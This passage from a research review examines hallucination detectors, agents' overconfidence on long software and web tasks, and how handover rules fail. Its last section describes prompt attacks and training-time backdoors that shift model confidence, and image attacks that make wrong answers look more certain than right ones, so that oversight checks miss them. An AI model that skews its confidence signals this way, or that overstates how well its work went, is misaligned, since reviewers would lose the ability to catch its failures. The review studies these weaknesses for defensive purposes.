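| ReDeEP | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The linear probe gives the clearest evidence of failed transfer because it worked fairly well when built and tested on the same dataset, but lost nearly all of that skill when moved from RAGTruth to SQuAD. ReDeEP's score is weak evidence about transfer because it was close to chance on SQuAD in any case. In the other direction, a linear probe built on SQuAD scored 0.45 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.80 for one built on RAGTruth.

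ReDeEP doesn't train weights on activations, but its tuned settings can also be specific to a dataset. On Llama-3 8B's answers to a third dataset, Dolly, it scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

RAGTruth and SQuAD differ in their labels as well as their subject matter. People labelled RAGTruth, and a single unsupported detail in a paragraph makes an answer a hallucination. In SQuAD, which a language model labelled, an error is usually a short wrong answer. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this difference in what counts as wrong.

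Linear probes also did poorly when moved between the three RAGTruth tasks, which share the same annotators. Probes trained on one task scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on the others. But they scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task they were trained on, so this comparison can't show a large drop. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with a simple rule like theirs and testing it on a dataset not used to build or tune it. They do not claim that a transferable detector is impossible.

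### Hallucination neurons in six domains

In 2025 Gao and colleagues reported that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers were enough to predict its hallucinations. They found these "hallucination neurons" using general trivia questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested whether the same neurons predict hallucinations in other fields.

They gave five models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 1,000 questions in each of six domains: trivia, legal rulings, the tone of financial news, school science, moral judgments and security flaws in computer code. For every question, they scored each neuron by

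contribution = activation × length of the neuron's output weight vector

so that a neuron counts for more if it is active and has a strong effect on later layers. They then trained a classifier to predict from these scores whether the answer was wrong. The training penalizes every nonzero weight, which leaves a small set of neurons in use. Finally, they tested each domain's classifier on all six domains. The table shows the average AUROC over the five models.

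| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morals | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

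The classifiers' average score is 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The score fell for all five models, by between 0.160 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.294 (Phi-3.5-mini). Code lowers both averages because the classifiers built on code barely worked even on code. Without code, the averages are 0.82 and 0.59, so the gap is slightly wider.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that each domain has its own hallucination neurons. The transfer scores are solid evidence that the classifiers are specialized, but they don't show that the specialization follows subject matter, because the answer format also varies between domains. The trivia questions have open answers, the law and science questions are multiple choice, and the moral and code questions ask for one of two labels. Transfer was best between law and science, especially in Mistral-7B, where it reached 0.873 in one direction and 0.845 in the other.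 Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both fields involve structured reasoning, but the shared multiple-choice format seems at least as likely an explanation.

A few transferred classifiers did much worse than chance. In Nemotron-4B, the code classifier had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, so it ranked a wrong answer as safer than a right one about four times in five. A system that used it to decide which answers to hand to a person would hand over mostly right answers and keep the wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi read this as a sign of opposed mechanisms in the network. For questions with two labels, a more mundane explanation is possible. If a model's errors are mostly false alarms on code and mostly misses on moral questions, a classifier that learned to distrust one label on code would distrust the label that is more often right on moral questions. Some of the test sets were also very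 small, the smallest with 26 answers, so the averages are more reliable than the extremes.

The selected neurons mark errors but don't cause them. Switching them off changed the hallucination rate by about 0.2 percentage points, no more than chance would explain. The selection was also unstable. When the researchers retrained a classifier on the same data with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons picked in either run were picked in both. Finding different neurons in another domain is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism there is different.

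Signals that need no training can also work better in some domains than in others. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) had four small models rate the claims in their own answers from 1 to 10. The AUROC of these ratings was 0.715 on commonsense questions, 0.555 on open-domain questions and 0.710 on a set built around common misconceptions, labelled "scientific" in the benchmark. These figures are rough because each domain has only 200 answers. Only five of the commonsense answers were hallucinated, so the ranking of a single one can move that score by up to 0.2.

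Cherif also found that three of the six detection methods tended to give higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. One of them was semantic entropy, perhaps because the small models kept repeating the same misconception when they were wrong. The benchmark reports these three methods with their scores reversed. Someone using a detector on new material without labelled answers would not know to reverse the scores.

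### Did the detector learn the wrong cue, or does the model lose the distinction?

A detector may fail on new material for either of two reasons. It may have learned a cue, such as JSON in the prompt, that happened to accompany errors in its training data. The model's activations may then still separate true from false on the new material, and a probe trained on that material would work. Alternatively, the activations may separate true from false less clearly when the text is unlike the model's training data, in which case retraining the probe would help much less.

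The transfer experiments mostly suggest that detectors fail on new material because they learned the wrong cues. On SQuAD, a linear probe trained on that dataset scored 0.69, compared with 0.51 for the transferred probe, so the activations contained information that the transferred probe missed. In five of the six domains that Vaddi and Vaddi tested, classifiers trained on the domain itself scored about 0.8 or better.

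Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, designed an experiment to isolate the other explanation. They altered the text of true and false statements while keeping the meaning recoverable, by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging the clauses the way the film character Yoda does, or translating the statements into French or Spanish. In another version, they negated each statement, making true statements false and false ones true. They trained and tested new probes on each version. A probe trained only on misspelled statements can't have learned a cue specific to clean ones, so such a cue can't explain its failures.

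The detectors were a linear probe, a small neural network, and P(True), which has no fitted weights but used six worked examples in the prompt. The researchers measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model using perplexity, which is 1 divided by the length-adjusted token probability. If the model gives a text's tokens an average probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if the average is 0.1, the perplexity is 10. For one family of models with public training data, the researchers confirmed that text with high perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rare in that data.

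On the original statements of the simplest dataset, True-False, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues fit a straight line to each set of results and report its slope, β, where a more negative β means a faster decline.

| Dataset | Method | β |
|---|---|---|
| True-False | Linear probe | −0.43 |
| True-False | Neural-network probe | −0.46 |
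| True-False | P(True) | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Neural-network probe | −0.47 |
| OpenBookQA (science with some reasoning) | Neural-network probe | −0.77 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Neural-network probe | −1.76 |

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. The slopes are standardized, so they can't be read as points of AUROC lost per step. The slope for MMLU is below −1, which would be impossible if both axes were standardized in the usual way. A separate comparison of the same probe, model and dataset puts it at −0.53. The declines also varied widely between models, from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested. The probes were therefore not more robust on bigger models, although P(True) held up slightly better as model size increased.

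Haller and colleagues then kept only the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test. The AUROC was higher on these, but it fell at least as fast, with a slope of −0.67 against −0.53 for all questions. Missing knowledge evidently doesn't explain why the model's activations separated true from false less well once the wording changed. Familiar topics were no more robust, since the AUROC fell steeply on high-school history questions, which had low perplexity to begin with, while it held up well on sociology and marketing.

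Perplexity doesn't fully explain the drops in AUROC, since translation barely raised perplexity but reduced AUROC more than the other changes did. Negation neither raised perplexity nor reduced AUROC. This helps explain an earlier finding by Levinstein and Herrmann that SAPLMA, a neural-network probe trained on plain statements, fell to chance on negated ones. A probe trained on negated statements does well, so the earlier probe failed because it had learned a wrong cue. With typos, odd word order and translation, however, the model's internal distinction between true and false statements seems to weaken.

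This part of the evidence applies best to text that users supply, because a model's own answers are usually fluent and rarely contain scrambled word order. Some alterations may have corrupted facts in the text, for example through a typo in a name or a mistranslated term, and no probe could recover those facts.

### Where detectors kept working

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found that hallucination detectors transferred well between different prompts. It studied errors about facts that a model knows, defined as those it gave correctly in all six attempts. The researchers then asked each question again after a new opening text. Some openings demanded accuracy, some imitated a hesitant user, some were realistic requests, and one told a story, with typos, about a weak student who only needs to pass a test. Between 4% and 14% of the known answers were now wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B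 had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

Different kinds of opening caused largely different errors, with any two kinds sharing only 29% to 47% of all the errors that either caused. A linear probe trained on errors from one kind still worked on the others, with a loss of less than 5%. However, the model and the source of the questions stayed the same, and every error concerned a known fact. Llama-3.1-8B failed all six attempts on 31% of the trivia questions, while the realistic openings caused errors on only about 3% of all questions. The result therefore covers roughly a tenth of the model's trivia errors, and the probe may not catch the rest.

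Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested whether hallucination detectors transfer between models in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Their detectors score each token as the model writes, to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details. To produce the training labels, a Claude model with web search checked the details in thousands of long answers. These labels are imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and in a test with planted errors, the labelling system caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

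The researchers trained a detector on each of five models, using that model's own answers, then tested it on text from the other models. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own text. Detectors based on larger models did better, and text from larger models was harder to check, presumably because it contains true details that a smaller model hasn't learned.

They also tested other kinds of material. With Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe scored 0.87 both on long factual answers like those in its training data and on medical answers, which were not in that data. It scored 0.86 on mathematics problems, where there are usually no names or dates to invent. Semantic entropy scored 0.60 on the medical answers and 0.79 on the mathematics problems. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both methods scored 0.85 on mathematics.

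Answer length mattered more. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. Having to train on long answers is inconvenient because short ones are much cheaper to label.

Even with the best of these detectors, a person would still have a lot to check. A stronger version, which also slightly adjusts the language model's weights, caught about 70% of invented details in long answers at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. If 200 of 1,000 details were invented, it would catch about 140, miss 60 and flag 80 that were correct. When the researchers made the model decline to answer whenever a token's score was too high, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half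 of the correct answers.

The evidence that detectors transfer between datasets is much weaker. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAP, a probe that reads all of a model's layers together and learns which to weight. The researchers trained and tested it on twenty pairs of question datasets and say that it stays highly reliable on unfamiliar data. But they report most of these results as percentage gains over other probes, which don't show how well CLAP itself scored. A rise from 0.55 to 0.57, for example, would be a gain of 3.6%.

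The two transfer scores reported in full are low. On Llama 7B, CLAP scored 0.82 on the trivia dataset it was trained on and 0.57 on questions about which country a city is in. When trained on another general-knowledge dataset, it scored 0.87 on that dataset and 0.56 on the city questions. CLAP's largest average gain, 45%, was over semantic entropy probes on Llama 7B. Even if CLAP averaged 0.70 across the pairs, the probes would have averaged 0.48, so the gain mostly reflects how badly the probes transferred.

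### Why these results can all be true

The studies changed different things, and the results follow what each one kept fixed.

| Test | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | Opening text of the prompt | Model, question source, kind of error | Loss under 5% |
| Obeso and colleagues, other models | Model that wrote the text | Prompts, labelling method | AUROC lower by 0.02–0.04 |
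| Obeso and colleagues, medicine | Subject | Model, long answers, labelling method | No loss |
| Obeso and colleagues, answer length | Short to long answers | Model | AUROC about 0.10 below probes trained on long answers |
| Suresh and colleagues | Question dataset | Model, short factual answers | 0.82 to 0.57 and 0.87 to 0.56 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Subject and often answer format | Model | 0.78 to 0.56 |
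| Dubanowska and colleagues | Dataset, task and labelling method | Model | 0.51, against 0.69 for a fresh probe |

A detector tends to keep working on new material when what counts as an error stays the same. An invented citation is an error whichever model writes it, so a detector can judge it in another model's text. The errors that Simhi and colleagues studied depend much more on the model. Even on questions that two models both had the knowledge to answer, shared errors made up only 9% to 16% of the total, and probes worked less well when trained on examples that did not come from the model's own errors. The two findings on transfer between models therefore concern different kinds of error.

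A broad training set probably helps too. Obeso and colleagues trained their main detectors on about 25,000 answers from five models, covering many subjects and both short and long replies, which makes it harder for a detector to rely on a shortcut like JSON. Most of the failed transfers involved probes trained on a single dataset. But no experiment here varied only the breadth of the training data, and CLAP's failure on city questions shows that a set of varied trivia isn't broad enough. The mathematics result is the best sign that a probe can learn something more general than the errors in its training labels.

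These results don't contradict the finding that a model's internal distinction weakens on altered text, because the transfer studies barely tested altered text. Simhi and colleagues put typos in one of their prompts, but the questions and answers that followed had none.

A company that wants to use an existing detector on new material needs a few hundred labelled answers of the kind its system will produce to find out which problem it has. It can then compare the old detector with a rule that predicts errors from the task alone and with a new probe trained on some of those answers. If the new probe works and the old detector doesn't, retraining will fix the detector. If both fail, the activations may hold too little usable information about errors on that material, and the company will need another signal or more human review.

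## Do agents know when they are failing at long tasks?

An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a command or searching the web, and reads the result before choosing its next action. In tests, agents greatly overestimated their chances of success. Their confidence partway through a task barely helped predict whether they would succeed. On web searches, their confidence after finishing was a much better guide to whether they had succeeded, but by then it is too late to prevent any harm the agent has done.

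### Why an agent's confidence is harder to assess

An agent's confidence during a long task is harder to check than a model's confidence in a trivia answer, which a researcher can mark as soon as the model writes it. An agent may take thirty steps, and often nobody can tell whether it has succeeded until the end. The individual steps are often hard to mark too, because several different actions may be sensible at any point. Researchers then have only one label, success or failure, for thirty confidence figures.

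Early errors also carry forward. If a task needs 20 correct steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it succeeds in about 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). An agent with perfectly calibrated confidence in each step would report 95% at every step of a task it will probably fail. This estimate can be too pessimistic, though, because agents sometimes notice a mistake and recover.

The agent also reads more of its own earlier output, and more of the results of its actions, with every step. After a mistake, this text may describe a situation unlike any in the data used to check the agent's calibration. Distribution shift can therefore build up within a single task.

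Some failures also depend on chance. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents scientific problems, such as using images to estimate the distance of galaxies. They ran each combination of model, instructions and time limit five times. In 42% of the combinations, the agent finished on some runs and ran out of time on others. Even an ideal forecast made before the start could not have predicted which of these runs would finish.

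### Confidence before, during and after a software task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that typically require changes to several files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success. It could read the code but not run it. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far, and afterward it saw the finished change, called a patch.

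The table shows the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before | Halfway | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 63% (0.51) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 80% (0.64) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

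In the ordinary review after the work, the agents rated 72% of the failed patches at least 70% likely to succeed. A handover rule with a 70% threshold would have let all of those patches through. Comparing models would not have helped much either. Before the work began, all three made the same forecast of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared forecasts were correct.

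Seeing the finished patch did not make the models better at ranking successes above failures. All three did this slightly better before starting work, possibly because a plausible patch distracts from the difficulty of the task. However, the differences in AUROC are too small to be reliable, since each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks. On one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it did not know the exact name of a setting. It raised this to 82% after seeing a neat patch, but the patch failed.

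Confidence usually fell as the work went on, even on successful attempts. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. The drop was slightly larger on tasks it solved (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points), so a rule that called in a person whenever Claude's confidence fell sharply would have interrupted good attempts at least as readily as bad ones. Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) still improved from 0.31 to 0.21 over the same period, because its average estimate moved closer to its success rate.

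### Does it help to look for bugs?

For the last column of the table, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to search for flaws before giving its estimate, instead of asking it whether the patch was correct. This lowered the ECE for every model, for example from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed patches rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%.

One of the patches was meant to add an identifier to the search results of a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer read further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that an agent asked whether a patch is correct mostly collects evidence that it is.

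A prompt can also improve calibration by making the agent more pessimistic about everything, so the researchers compared how far the bug-hunting prompt lowered estimates on good and bad patches. For GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the prompt added no information about which patches were bad. An ordinary statistical correction of GPT's original estimates lowered their ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting. For Gemini, estimates fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and for Claude by 8 and 16. This suggests that bug-hunting helped those two models find real errors, although neither difference is statistically significant. The prompt also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

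Favouring their own work can't be the main reason agents are overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches 23 points more than Gemini's, but Gemini gave GPT's patches 19 points more than its own. Both models were overconfident in every case.

Giving an agent something to check its answer against improves its self-assessment more than telling it to check. In experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, agents predicted their own scores and on average overestimated them. The smallest model was the most overconfident. A full recipe for the task sharply reduced the error, but stronger instructions to verify the answer did not. Whatever the instructions, about three quarters of the agents only checked that their answer had the right format. The researchers then provided a tool that scored the current answer against the true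 solution. On the three tasks where a specialist model beat the general one, the tool cut one model's average overestimate from 9% of the gap between the specialist and general models' scores to almost zero. A real system would have to rely on a weaker check, such as a set of solved examples.

Agents can also misjudge which part of a system to trust. On a set of astronomy questions, the largest language model scored 97% answering directly, and a specialist model scored 67%. The agents still used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%.

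### Long web searches

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. They tested five models with downloadable weights on two sets of web-browsing questions, one English and one Chinese, and on text questions from Humanity's Last Exam. An agent could make up to 80 searches and page visits and reported its confidence at each one.

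Halfway through, average stated confidence was 77%, but only 31% of attempts succeeded. The AUROC of this confidence was about 0.60. None of the token-probability signals did better, and combining the signals did not help. At 90% of the way through, every signal still had an AUROC below 0.70. The AUROC of stated confidence then rose to 0.85 at the final step.

The gap between 77% and 31% overstates the overconfidence, because the two figures measure different things. In the main experiments, the researchers asked the agents how likely their next action was to turn up relevant information. An agent can be right that a search will be useful and still fail to answer the question. The AUROC result is more robust. When the researchers asked one of the models about the final answer instead, its confidence was again a weak predictor early on and a much better one at the end.

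Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to "path switching", in which an agent gives up one line of search and tries another. They detected switches from phrases such as "let me try a different approach". On the English browsing questions, 87% of attempts contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over its first four searches. The fourth search combined the clues and led to the right person, and confidence rose to 95%. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence fell below 60% would have ended the attempt just before it succeeded.

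Confidence became more informative after the last path switch, as we would expect if switching is the cause. For one model, GLM-4.7, AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps later on hard questions, and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones. However, the later measurements are also closer to the end of the attempt, when the agent has seen more evidence, so switching may account for only part of the rise.

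The final score was good, unlike in the reviews of software patches, where AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58. This is probably because a search agent can compare its answer with the clues in the question, and often detects that it has found nothing. A software reviewer that can't run the code has less evidence to judge by.

### Handing over before the damage is done

Li and colleagues also tested a rule that treats an attempt as failing whenever confidence is below a threshold. The table converts their average results into rough numbers for 1,000 attempts, of which 620 would fail and 380 would succeed.

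| When the rule is applied | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes interrupted or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 385 | 180 |
| Halfway | 90% | 595 | 335 |
| At the end | 80% | 285 | 15 |
| At the end | 90% | 470 | 65 |

The halfway rule with a 90% threshold catches nearly every failure because it hands over about 930 of the 1,000 attempts. Picking 930 at random would catch about 577 failures, so the signal helps catch fewer than 20 more.

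For web searches, it is reasonable to wait until the agent finishes before checking its confidence. Li and colleagues compared a system that pauses to reconsider when confidence drops with one that lets the agent finish and restarts it if its final confidence is low. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate with both models and on all three question sets. Restarting works here because a failed search changes nothing in the world. An agent that has deleted a database or sent a payment can't start again so easily, and checking its confidence at the end is too late to prevent the mistake.

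Early confidence may predict success somewhat better on tasks where actions have lasting effects. On TerminalBench, where agents type commands into a computer, three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through the task. The agents also changed direction less often, which fits the path-switching explanation. But Kaddour and colleagues, who used different models and a separate agent to make the estimates, found halfway AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.64 on software tasks. It is therefore far from certain that early confidence is more reliable on coding tasks.

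A second model watching the agent may give an earlier warning. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 read GLM-4.7's searches and look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the task, this method had an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. It still misses many failures, and the researchers tried it with only one pair of models. Where a mistake can't be undone, it seems safer to require a person's approval for the dangerous action, however confident the agent is.

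### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident, but Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used it to improve confidence. At each step, the agent states the chance that its whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt is over, every step receives a reward based on the outcome:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

This is the Brier score turned into a reward, where c is the confidence at that step and Y is the outcome of the whole attempt. If one in five attempts succeeds from a given step, a confidence of 20% earns 0.84 on average and a confidence of 50% earns 0.75. The training also rewards the agent for completing the task.

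An agent's confidence could have a high AUROC even if the agent can't tell when an attempt is going wrong. The agent might only recognize easy tasks, or its confidence might just fall as an attempt gets longer, since failed attempts tend to run longer. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, a rule that lowered confidence with every step had an AUROC of 0.82 over whole attempts, compared with 0.74 for the untrained agent's confidence.

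Hathidara therefore made several comparisons. One ranks all steps together, and another compares only average confidence on different tasks. A third compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of difficulty. A stricter version of this compares only steps at the same position in each attempt. The table shows AUROC in ALFWorld for a 7-billion-parameter model. The control received the same training without the reward for accurate confidence, and the last column gives the range over four versions of the full method.

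| Comparison | Steps | Untrained | Control | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts together | First | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64–0.70 |
| All attempts together | First three | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between tasks | First three | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task | First three | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Same task and same position | All | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61–0.69 |

The clearest gain from training is at the first step, before the agent has seen the result of any action. The trained agent still could not tell attempts at the same task apart at that point, so it must have learned to recognize which tasks it was likely to fail. That helps in deciding which tasks to give to a person from the start, but not in deciding when to interrupt an attempt, which requires telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Training did not reliably improve that ability, although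 the test was weak because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training.

Calibration improved much more, with the ECE falling from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. This was mostly because average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the share of steps that belonged to successful attempts, which was about 6%. An agent that reported 6% at every step would have had an ECE near zero.

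Training one signal can also damage another. In separate experiments on recorded attempts, Hathidara measured how spread out the model's token probabilities were. Before training, this spread predicted failure better than stated confidence did. Training lowered its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.40 in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, and from 0.81 to 0.43 in WebShop, a simulated online store. The model was then most certain of its words during failing attempts. A company that used token probabilities to trigger handovers would have had to replace that signal, even though stated confidence had improved.

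The ALFWorld gains carried over to tasks the agent had not trained on, but these were also household chores in the same simulation. For TextWorld, Hathidara trained the agent again on the new games. Its ability to tell attempts at the same game apart improved slightly over the first three steps but remained close to chance, and Hathidara could not establish that the confidence reward caused the improvement. In WebShop, the trained agent succeeded in under 2% of live attempts, too few to judge. None of the experiments trained an agent in one environment and tested its confidence in another.

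## Can a hostile prompt or tampered model distort confidence?

An attacker can defeat a handover rule by lowering the model's confidence in right answers, which causes needless handovers, or by raising its confidence in wrong answers, which causes missed failures. Researchers have done both. Hostile wording lowered language models' stated confidence, usually by less than ten points on average. The clearest cases of high confidence in wrong answers come from image-reading models to which the attacker had full access, and from older chatbots whose users simply stated something false.

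### Attacks on stated confidence

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested only attacks with the first aim, lowering confidence. They attacked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical exam questions, questions about common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. They measured the models' stated confidence in one of four ways: given directly with the answer, given after reasoning, given after rating each step of the reasoning, or averaged over several sampled answers.

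Some attacks changed the question while roughly keeping its meaning. Others added text to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model. The table shows average results, with added random words as a control.

| Attack | Model | Confidence lost (points) | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered question, first method | Both | 5.8 | 22% | 35% |
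| Altered question, second method | Both | 7.6 | 42% | 74% |
| Added text | Llama-3-8B | 10.3 | 56% | 62% |
| Random added words | Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 45% | 62% |
| Added text | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.6 | 7% | 26% |
| Random added words | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8 | 6% | 21% |

The largest average drop in confidence was 29.5 points, in one of the 24 combinations of model, question set and way of asking. The first method lowered confidence on only 29% of questions, but by an average of 18.5 points when it worked. If answers below 80% confidence go to a person for review, a correct answer that drops from 90% to 71.5% would be reviewed unnecessarily. The models were most vulnerable when they rated each step separately, which already gave the lowest confidence. In smaller tests, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o lost an average of 4 to 7 points.

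It is less clear that attacking confidence caused the answers to change. On Llama, random words barely moved confidence but changed almost as many answers as the hostile text did. The reported maximum, in which every right answer changed, is also unreliable. In one such setting, the published percentages are all multiples of one seventh, so Llama probably started with only seven right answers.

These attacks do not show that hidden failures are as easy to cause. Obadinma and Zhu expect attacks that raise confidence to have "less room", because the models are already very confident. But an attacker may not need to raise confidence. If an altered question produces a wrong answer while confidence stays at 90%, the handover rule misses the failure.

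Two of their other results suggest that stated confidence responds too weakly to damaged input to serve as a warning. Hostile inputs designed only to cause mistakes reduced accuracy on a sentiment test but lowered confidence by at most 5 points. When the researchers deleted most of the words in a question, average confidence changed by less than 15 points, although the answers changed more and more often. Probes aren't a safe substitute, since Haller and colleagues found that typos and rearranged clauses weaken them too.

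The defences did poorly. Obadinma and Zhu tested two that alter every incoming prompt to break up hostile text. On Llama, neither reduced the attack's effect by much, and both changed the model's confidence on harmless prompts. Paraphrasing did so for 34% to 92% of harmless prompts, depending on the setting, and in one case raised average confidence by 25 points. A defence meant to prevent needless handovers could therefore cause missed failures. Two filters designed to block suspicious prompts let most attacks through in most settings.

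A more basic precaution is to control who can edit the system prompt. When the researchers altered existing system prompts instead of questions, average confidence fell by 5 to 11 points, depending on the method. Confidence also shifted greatly when a prompt explicitly asked the model to express confidence differently.

### Models tampered with during training

An attacker may also tamper with a model before a company starts using it. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, gave four models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain cue. Their aim was again to lower confidence. When the cue was present, the model spread its probability more evenly over the options in a multiple-choice question but still picked the same answer. Without the cue it behaved normally, so a company that checked calibration on ordinary questions would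 probably not notice the backdoor.

With the simplest cue, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for three models and 97% for the fourth, Yi-34B. "Success" meant any increase in uncertainty, so these rates don't measure how many answers would have crossed a handover threshold. But the training pushed the models towards giving all six options the same probability, about 17% each. A model that reached that point would hand over every question containing the cue.

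The backdoor carried over to biomedical questions in three of the models, but the success rate for Mistral-7B fell to 57%. The researchers tried three defences, all on Mistral-7B. Further training on clean data left the success rate at 100%, and a filter that removes suspicious words left it at 98%. Deleting the 20% of weights closest to zero lowered it to 77%.

These were small models from 2024, tested only on multiple-choice questions, and nothing in the experiment raised confidence in a wrong answer. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a later attempt to do that, in which researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. Calibration got worse, but the change was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that modern models may resist such training, and notes that Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer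 in two of three sampled prompts before training began. Three prompts are too few to establish this. The training was also limited and included a penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour, so the weak result is little evidence that a determined attacker would fail.

### Reversing the ranking of right and wrong answers

Image classifiers provided the first evidence that an attacker can pursue both aims at once. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) lowered confidence in right predictions and raised it in wrong ones without changing any predicted label. Their attack defeated ordinary classifier confidence, a network designed to reject uncertain cases, and ensembles, which had degraded least under accidental image distortion in tests by Ovadia and colleagues.

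In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) extended the result to models that give written answers to questions about images. They tested both aims on four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and three question sets. The attacker had full access to the model and could change the image slightly, but the written answer had to stay exactly the same. The researchers attacked seven signals, including token probability and probes on internal activations.

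Without an attack, the median AUROC of these signals was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. When the attacker knew which answers were right, it fell to 0.09 or lower in all twelve combinations, meaning a wrong answer nearly always looked more certain than a right one. A real attacker would rarely know this, so the researchers also tested an attacker who guessed which answers were right from the model's own confidence. For the two signals tested this way, the median AUROC was between 0.29 and 0.44, still worse than chance.

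They also measured the effect on a handover rule based on internal activations, with a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on normal images. Under attack, the rule accepted up to 85% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For example, out of 1,000 wrong answers, the rule would normally stop 900, but in this worst case about 765 of those would get through. In one combination, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74% to 18%, on a test set where half the answers were right. After the researchers adjusted for the models' normal error rate, the system was less accurate with the rule than if it had accepted every answer.

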